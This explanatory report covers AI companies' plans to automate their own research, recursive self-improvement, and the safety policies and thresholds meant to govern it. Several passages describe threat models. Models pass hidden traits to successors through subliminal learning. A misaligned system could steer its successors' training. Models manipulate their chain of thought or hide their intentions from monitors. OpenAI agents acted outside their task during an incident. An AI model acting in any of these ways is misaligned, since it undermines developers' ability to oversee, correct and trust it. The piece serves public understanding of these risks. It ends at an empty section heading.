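# AI companies' plans to automate their own research and their warnings about self-improving AI

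## Automated AI research and why it is feared

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI by writing code, running experiments, interpreting results and choosing what to try next. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already give much of this work to their own models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes automating it as an aim these companies share. Some of them also warn that humans could lose control of AI that can build its own successors.

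OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also trains its own models, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what such models can do, particularly how long a task they can finish unaided.

### How a frontier model is made

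A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that determine how the system turns an input into an output. In the main stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward it for the kinds of answers they want. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the result as "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Developers find out much of what a model does by testing it.

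A full training run is far too expensive to use for trying out ideas, so researchers do most of their work on a smaller scale first. For example, before a new filter for removing poor text from the training data goes into the full run, someone has to think of it, decide that it deserves computing time, write the code, and prepare one dataset with the filter and one without. They then train a small model on each dataset and watch both runs in case they crash. Finally, they judge whether the filter made the model better and whether the gain would hold in a model a thousand times larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same sequence and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

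AI can take over parts of every step, but it has gone furthest in coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an engineer can now give Claude a goal and let it work out the method. Agents (AI systems that act on a computer over many steps) also launch experiments, monitor them and fix the ones that fail. Models grade the outputs of other models, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is done on a massive scale to filter training data and mark solutions. At the workshop that led to the report, one company employee described using AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

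Choosing what to work on is harder to hand over to AI. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is a much smaller task than deciding what a laboratory should do next year, and Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals. AI can write the code for a large training run, monitor its progress, and may find ways to make it cheaper, but the run still needs chips, electricity and time. At OpenAI, people also still decide whether to scale a system up, pause it or deploy it.

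### From Good's argument to recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines might design better machines is older than any of these companies. The British statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that there would be an "explosion" once people could put a machine to work designing a better one. He named both utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes.

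Good's better-known version dates from 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote this usually drop Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

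Good's premises are enough to imply a better machine but not an explosion, which depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose one unit of improvement in one round of research makes *r* more units possible in the next. If *r* is 0.5, the rounds bring 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never passes 2. If *r* is 1.5, they bring 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, and each round brings more than the last for as long as *r* stays above 1.

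Several things push that number down. In the mathematical model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), only a fraction of the possible gain survives development and reaches a working successor, and improvements become harder to find as capability rises. Steps that AI cannot speed up also limit the gain. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and left the last tenth unchanged, the whole would go only ten times faster, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain that a strong enough loop would produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. Real systems run into limits long before that, so growth slows and the curve becomes S-shaped. Nobody knows when that slowdown would come in AI research.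 The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether to expect rapid acceleration or an early plateau, and each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favor the other.

This loop is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI helps build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. RSI does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, though the name suggests one.

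### Research tools, supervised automation and full RSI

Much confusion comes from using one name for very different divisions of labor. In the earlier example of a filter for training data, a researcher who has the idea, asks a model for a script and checks it line by line is using AI as a research tool. In supervised automation, AI does most of the research work while people set goals, judge results and decide whether to proceed. The researcher asks for cleaner training data, agents invent and test forty filters overnight, and the researcher decides which, if any, to adopt. In full RSI, an AI system designs and develops its successor without people directing the work. The system itself would choose data quality as the thing to improve, test the filters, adopt one and train the next model with it.

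The research group Epoch AI has a scale that helps to place actual work between these points. Its _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. A rating of 5 on some tasks would not amount to full RSI, because people could still be choosing the goals and deciding what goes into the next model. The share of work that AI does is not decisive either, because a company could automate 99% of its research and still supervise it. That supervision would be nominal, though, if the people in charge approved whatever the agents produced without understanding it.

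AI companies define RSI differently. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only fully autonomous improvement, according to the Associated Press report *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic uses the narrow definition, in which an AI system is "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Genewein and colleagues define RSI broadly and think a form of it is plausibly happening already, with models producing better training data for the next generation. OpenAI distinguishes "progress toward RSI", which it measures now, from "full RSI", which it does not yet know how to reach safely. By OpenAI's description, the "automated AI researcher" it hopes to have by March 2028 would fall short of full RSI because it would work under human supervision, although Fortune (2026) reports that it could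 set its own research questions.

Marketing uses these terms even more loosely. Tom's Hardware noted that the Chinese developer MiniMax sold a model as "self-evolving". The same article carried a complaint from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction and called it a step toward self-improvement. Academic usage is also inconsistent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-reward" cover methods that differ enormously in ambition and risk. Having a model rewrite its own draft answer, for example, is much less ambitious and risky than having it train its replacement.

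### How automation could lead to loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers intend, including in situations its training did not cover, which is the difficult part. Pachocki gives the example of a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company, in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. A misaligned system might cause this, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people might also cause it by deliberately releasing highly autonomous AI.

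The fears about automated research concern a future system. Nobody has built full RSI, as Anthropic said in June and Scribner (2026) said in September in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of its time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Its evidence stops in December 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and treated that as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that could make them possible.

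#### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Models already help write the training data for later models, grade their answers and write the code that trains them. If a model has learned to present failed work as finished, it might also give such work high marks when grading, and so teach its successor the same habit. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound this way, becoming more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models.

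Data can carry a flaw without looking suspicious. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) investigates subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through outputs unrelated to the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed the effect through successive models. The researchers gave a small open model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left. That copy generated the numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations. They repeated the experiment three times, and the preference was still there at the end of each run.

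A preference for owls is harmless, and the setup favored transmission. Every generation started from the same base model, and earlier experiments had found that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model or behave alike. A company's next model may not meet either condition. The experiment makes it credible that models can inherit hidden flaws, but the trait slowly faded over the generations, so the result doesn't support the idea that such flaws grow.

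In a worse scenario, a misaligned system would deliberately use its role in the research process to shape its successors toward its own goals. Several workshop participants raised this possibility, which Toner and colleagues class as more speculative.

#### Work that people cannot check

Automation can make it harder for people to catch inherited flaws. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap" between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap by increasing the need for oversight while reducing people's ability to provide it. Agents produce more code, run more experiments and make more decisions than people did, and if each new model is a bigger jump than the last, each decision carries more risk. Meanwhile, a company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to notice something odd. Some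 results may also be too hard to follow, for instance because they rest on new mathematics.

Human review is already under mild strain at Anthropic, where checking code has become a bottleneck. A company in that position can slow the work to its reviewers' pace, check less of it, or have AI check it, in which case the review is only as good as the AI doing it. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies toward speed.

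Another weakening safeguard is developers' ability to read a model's reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in written steps, called a "chain of thought", which developers scan for signs of bad intent. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing anything down.

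Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them around the clock without the objections that monitoring human staff would raise. Researchers who no longer write code have more time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues note that this time could equally go to making models more capable.

#### Too little time to react

The remaining worry is that progress could become very fast, even if the AI has no hidden flaw. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit, estimates that perhaps a few dozen top researchers are behind the biggest innovations in AI today. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he asks what would happen if a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI that did research at that level. The article also cites a study, based on interviews with AI researchers, in which progress becomes two to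 20 times faster. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks.

Laws, safety standards and retraining programs take years, and faster AI research would not speed up most of the work behind them, such as hearings, negotiations and elections. A government might still be studying one generation of models when the next few were already in use. It might not even know that the newer models existed, since companies often use models internally before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues expect that faster research could lengthen that delay. Chan and colleagues allow that rapid progress might also push politicians to act sooner, but think that rules written in a hurry could be too broad or impossible to enforce.

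## What the companies have announced and what they have warned

OpenAI has set public dates for automating AI research, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have mostly made forecasts or described work already under way. The difference affects how far a company's plans conflict with its warnings. A company that sets a target commits itself to trying to reach it, while someone who makes a forecast may dread the outcome and may expect a rival to bring it about. Outsiders could check a report of current work if they had the company's data.

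| Company | Plan, expectation or progress | Kind of statement | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research intern by September 2026, automated researcher by March 2028 (October 2025) | Targets; OpenAI reports that it has met the first | No known safe route to full RSI (September 2026) |
| Anthropic | 60% or higher chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028 (May 2026) | Forecast by a co-founder | Full RSI might make loss of control more likely (June 2026) |
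| Google DeepMind | RSI a major factor in recent gains (November 2026) | Report, on a broad definition of RSI | More capable AI needs continued human oversight (November 2026) |
| xAI | Full automation by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest (2026) | Forecast by Musk | AI will inevitably escape human control (August 2026, second-hand) |

### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the two targets in a livestream with Pachocki in October 2025. Asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he preferred to aim for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and define what that meant. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes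 him as saying, "We may totally fail at this goal," but he thought the possible impact was large enough that the public should know about the attempt. He expected the systems to run on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

It is less clear how independent the 2028 system would be. In the livestream, Pachocki described a tool that would carry out large projects with limited supervision, from forming hypotheses to writing up the results. The Decoder described the goal as a "fully autonomous AI researcher". By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a system that "can work under human supervision". The company may have lowered its goal or just described it more carefully.

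OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) on November 6, about a week after the livestream. The company wrote that its systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It also said it treated the risks of superintelligent systems, those smarter than people in a great many important ways, as "potentially catastrophic".

OpenAI wrote that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as RSI came closer, but it left the answer open. It did say that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. If "deploy" means offering a system to customers, though, that rule would not cover a system that a company used only for its own research, and RSI would probably start with such a system.

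By August 2026, Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement (RSI) at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had met its target of creating an automated research intern, a day after acknowledging another incident of misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

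OpenAI wrote the definition of an intern and measured its own systems against it. Its September definition covers "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A year earlier, Pachocki had said that the intern should handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. The September definition doesn't mention proposing experiments, which is closer to the part of research that is hardest for AI. The announcement is good evidence that agents now do substantial research work at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they do everything the company intended when it set the target.

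In the same post, OpenAI wrote that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full RSI with an aligned system. It said it could not assume that safety work would keep pace with capabilities, and it noted that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It gave reasons for building an automated researcher but added that these "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It wrote that the decision to continue had to depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. OpenAI also promised to slow or stop work that it could not make safe enough.

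OpenAI said that it doesn't know how to get safely from the automated researcher it wants by 2028 to full recursive self-improvement (RSI). It did not say that it has no safe way to build the researcher itself. But it closed the post by calling progress toward aligned RSI important for its mission, so it isn't clear that OpenAI means to stop at the researcher.

Pachocki was blunter in *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published the same day. Based on internal results, he had "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into RSI. He also said that OpenAI was directing its research toward RSI. The company believed it could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but it had not made this a priority because RSI and automated alignment research felt more urgent.

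In the same essay, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Although he was steering OpenAI toward greatly accelerating AI research, he did not think this was the right thing for the research community to do collectively, especially in the short term.

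### Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known statements about timing are forecasts. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood by a prediction that AI could match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), he expected AI's growing skill at coding and research to drive this by creating a loop of self-improvement. The Forum's transcript shows that when the moderator asked whether humanity would get through the period without destroying itself, Amodei called that "a risk that if we all work together we can address".

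In May, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who heads the company's research institute, gave a more specific estimate in his newsletter piece *Automating AI Research*. He put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning a system plausibly capable of full recursive self-improvement, at 60% or more by the end of 2028. He did not expect it in 2026. He thought a smaller model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, but frontier models would be harder because they cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

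Clark came to this view "reluctantly", mostly from public evidence, including benchmarks for the kinds of work that go into AI research. One of them, CORE-Bench, tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Another benchmark tests how well AI systems can improve small open models through further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, against 51% for versions of the models that human researchers had trained.

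To get from these tasks to research as a whole, Clark argued that AI rarely advances through brilliant new ideas. Mostly, people take a system that works, make it bigger and fix what breaks, and he said AI was becoming very good at that sort of work. In May he did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but he doubted that it would need to, because it could still improve itself without them, only more slowly. This argument makes the forecast plausible, but the 60% is Clark's judgment after weighing the evidence, and another reader of the same benchmarks could reasonably choose a much lower or higher figure.

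Clark told Axios that by the end of 2028 it was more likely than not that someone could tell a system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do so on its own. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and a company with such a system could still insist on approving each step.

Clark worried that alignment methods that work today might fail once AI systems are much smarter than the people or systems supervising them, and that a model might give answers that make it look aligned while hiding its real intentions. In his example, an alignment method is 99.9% accurate and each generation of AI passes on only that share of what it received. After *n* generations, 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> is left, which is about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that every generation loses the same share and that nobody repairs the damage. Real developers test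 and correct their models, so it works better as an illustration of how small errors can add up over generations than as a prediction.

In a research agenda published the same week, Clark's institute warned of a possible "intelligence explosion". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the institute asks how to run a "fire drill" for one, which would test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions. Clark also suggested that rival countries might need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Axios called the agenda partly "a positioning play", since Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible company at the frontier.

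The company's fullest warning, *When AI builds itself* by Clark and Marina Favaro, followed on June 4, according to Scientific American. They wrote that full RSI was "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They described three possible futures. In the first, which they thought unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which seemed to them the likely direction given the evidence, companies reach supervised automation. The third is full RSI.

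Anthropic was least certain about alignment in that last future. Models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people had missed. They might be wise enough to halt development if they found none. Or flaws might compound until people lost control. Anthropic added that people might be unable to build and check the tools needed to tell which of these was happening. Unlike Clark's newsletter, the essay gave no date or probability for full RSI. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

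### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's leaders have been more reserved about dates. At Davos, Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, a slower forecast than Amodei's. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, he also said Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them". Axios described this as recursive self-improvement, but a model that keeps learning after its release is not necessarily designing its successor.

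In May, Clark judged Google DeepMind the most cautious of the three largest laboratories. He quoted its position that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible", which sets no deadline. Its executives have since spoken more freely. In August, its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, told a conference that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's enormous spending, according to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. The danger he warned of was financial: an "AI air pocket" in which companies spend the money and the revenue never comes. The Next Web put the timeline that executives imply at roughly 2027 to 2028 and questioned whether RSI was feasible by then.

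On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the laboratory, went further and called RSI a major factor in its recent gains. He was describing work already under way, but he used the term broadly. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems. That would count as supervised automation, or in some cases just as the use of research tools. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would keep human oversight to limit the risks of more capable systems.

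Musk has been the most eager to remove people from the process. In March he said of xAI's work on its Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop", ABC News reported. At a technology conference the same year, he predicted that AI development would be fully automated by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, according to TeamDay's summary of his talk, *Elon Musk*.

Musk's warning is also the starkest. In August, he told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026) objected in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that if nobody can ultimately control the technology, it hardly matters who builds it first. One could reply that the first developer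 might still influence the goals of an uncontrollable AI, but Landymore noted that Musk had not even claimed that only his company could be trusted. This account is second-hand, from The Information's report of the staff meeting, so Musk may have explained himself more fully there.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) called self-improvement "fraught with danger" and thought it might take a long time to achieve fully. They proposed "co-improvement" instead, in which developers deliberately train AI to do research with people, from coming up with ideas to running experiments. They expected this to be easier to achieve and safer. The paper is a research proposal and does not commit Meta to anything.

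### Startups founded to automate AI research

For some newer companies, automating AI research is the whole business. Richard Socher, who previously ran the search company You.com, leads Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build systems that run experiments to improve their own capabilities. Socher said in January that "AI is code, and AI can code," and that closing that loop could automate the scientific method. GV, one of the company's lead investors, puts its early funding at $650 million and its valuation at $4.65 billion on a page titled *Recursive Superintelligence*.

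Clark lists another startup, Mirendil, whose stated goal is "building systems that excel at AI R&D". A third, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system on its own AI architectures first. These are aims without stated deadlines, but they matter to the larger companies' choices because, if OpenAI or Anthropic decided to stop at supervised automation, several well-funded companies would still exist to pursue full automation. Google has a stake in this too. It backs Discovery Loop and provides it with computing power, and GV is the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

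### The charge against the companies

It is not necessarily wrong to warn of a danger and then go ahead. A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation could be fatal and still be right to perform it. To show that the companies are acting wrongly, a critic needs something like this argument:

1. Full RSI could cause loss of control, and no one knows how to prevent it.
2. Building an automated AI researcher brings full RSI closer.
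3. No one should hasten such a danger unless holding back would be worse.

If all of this is true, no one should build an automated AI researcher unless holding back would be worse. This holds even if full RSI is unlikely and loss of control is not its most probable result. The burden of proof is on the companies because they want to go ahead.

OpenAI has said that it doesn't know a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement, so it can hardly dispute the first premise. Pachocki's verdict on alignment and monitoring applied to every laboratory. Anthropic is more hopeful that AI itself might find the missing solutions, but that hope doesn't mean it already has them.

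Those who reject the premise think the danger is remote or that the companies have exaggerated it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the fear rests largely on the idea of a runaway superintelligence. He said a more grounded view is that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, in the form of help with coding. Attempts to have AI train and improve new systems, he said, had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. These limited results are a reason to doubt that full RSI is close, but they don't show that people could control it if it came.

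Others are suspicious of the companies' motives. In a post quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". A company can profit from a warning and still believe it, but neither the profit nor the belief shows whether the warning is correct.

Companies can more easily dispute the second premise. OpenAI can say that it is building a *supervised* researcher and has not decided to pursue rapid RSI. Kavukcuoglu can point to Google's promise of human oversight. Weston and Foerster give the most thorough reply of this kind, because they would train AI to collaborate from the start instead of adding supervision to a system built to work alone.

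The reply is weakest coming from OpenAI, which describes its research agents as contributing to its "progress toward RSI". Also, a system that can run a research project with little direction already has many of the skills it would need to run one with none, and a company could remove the supervision later. Such a system might still lack the judgment to choose worthwhile goals, in which case full RSI could remain a long way off. It is hard to deny that an automated researcher would bring full RSI somewhat closer, but the argument is much more serious if it would bring full RSI most of the way.

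The companies mostly rely on the exception in the third premise. OpenAI hopes that automated research could help solve alignment and build defenses against dangerous AI. Anthropic fears that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Musk, if the reports are accurate, thinks that his company must get there first. Their strongest critics reject the exception. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called the pursuit of fully autonomous AI research "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

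Whether holding back would be worse also depends on who holds back. If OpenAI stopped alone, a less careful company might take its place, but that could not happen if every company stopped. Pachocki believes OpenAI must work toward RSI to stay at the frontier, but he also wants developers to coordinate on slowing down where safety requires it. On that view, the exception applies to each company only while the others keep going.

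## What company safety policies say about automated research

Several frontier developers have published safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The companies write these policies themselves and can revise them, although some laws now require large developers to have one. OpenAI's promise to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe enough means little without a definition of "safe enough", which the companies try to provide in these policies. Anthropic's policy is the most specific about automated research, and in November 2026 the company declared that it had met its own threshold.

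### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic wrote in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to this.

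The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic's own short version, which SiliconANGLE quotes, is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The full test has four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
2. That pace is also double the fastest Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
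3. Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
4. If the trend continued, it would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms using it each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. To move at double that rate, a company would need to make two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain.

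To measure capability for this test, Anthropic has its own version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks. In a hypothetical case, Anthropic might expect the index to rise 10 points a year without AI's help, and the fastest it ever rose without that help might be 12 points a year. The threshold would then be 24 points, double the fastest rate. A rise of 22 points would fall short, even though it is more than double the expected rate. A rise of 25 would exceed the threshold, but it still wouldn't count if Anthropic attributed nearly all of the gain to a huge new supply of chips.

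Suppose the index keeps rising 12 points a year, but would rise only 6 without AI tools, which are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but this doesn't count either. Anthropic explicitly ruled it out in July, reasoning that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because a researcher who tests twice as many data filters may find far fewer than twice as many good ones. The baseline also gets harder to establish. Once every researcher works with AI, nobody can observe how fast the company would move without it, so Anthropic has to estimate that speed.

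### What Anthropic must do, and whether it may continue

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious "moonshot" security projects and reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its paid outside hackers do. These measures do not include a halt. Anthropic will report on all of them, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

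The same document sets out a tougher standard for the whole industry. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models did not pick up dangerous goals in training, allowing for the possibility that AI systems tampered with the evidence. Anthropic makes these recommendations but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one company paused alone, the least careful developers might set the pace.

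Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with a model past the threshold can already make such an argument. Anthropic would then wait until it could make one too.

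Neither situation seems to hold at the moment. Anthropic would struggle to show that no rival is close, because OpenAI says it has an automated research intern and wants a full automated researcher by 2028. Pachocki's view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough counts against the second situation. That leaves the middle case, in which several companies are close together and none can show that its models are safe. In that case Anthropic may continue, although it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing".

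Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to its mission. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals create the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the decision. This check is useful because that is the argument a company under competitive pressure is most likely to make.

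### OpenAI's two levels and its safety cases

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. By that description, the research intern OpenAI announced in September is at or near High.

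Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. The evidence would be either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of model improvement completed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, at which a generation would take about ten weeks, so a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's Critical level.

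OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, which for self-improvement mainly means securing the model against theft. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be for self-improvement, and promised that if a model reached Critical, it would halt further development until it had.

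The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger was different, announce the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

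OpenAI has reached a Critical level once, for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave early evidence in August 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model might qualify, and *Path to Astra* confirmed it on September 1. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards and preparing the model for release. This is some evidence that OpenAI applies its thresholds to its own models, but it doesn't test the promise to halt, which concerns a danger OpenAI had no agreed safeguards for. By then the company was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The new monitoring alone added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs.

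On September 28, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good answers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. For a training run in which agents write the code, developers might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would catch any tampering with the data, and that people could stop the run in time, and support each claim with test results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since AI is harder to analyze than an aircraft.

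Under this approach, OpenAI would have to justify every run, so nobody would first need to settle whether research had become two or five times faster, as they would with a threshold. The approach also applies to models still inside the laboratory, where automated research takes place. OpenAI's earlier *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covered internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model had to pass one review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. But OpenAI still writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

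A safety case also depends on who gathers the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form as a safety case. It presents a chain of eight claims about misalignment, beginning with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. One section is Claude's review of the assessment. A second reader may catch mistakes, but Anthropic warns in its policy that at the research threshold, AI may have produced much of the evidence about its own safety.

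### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

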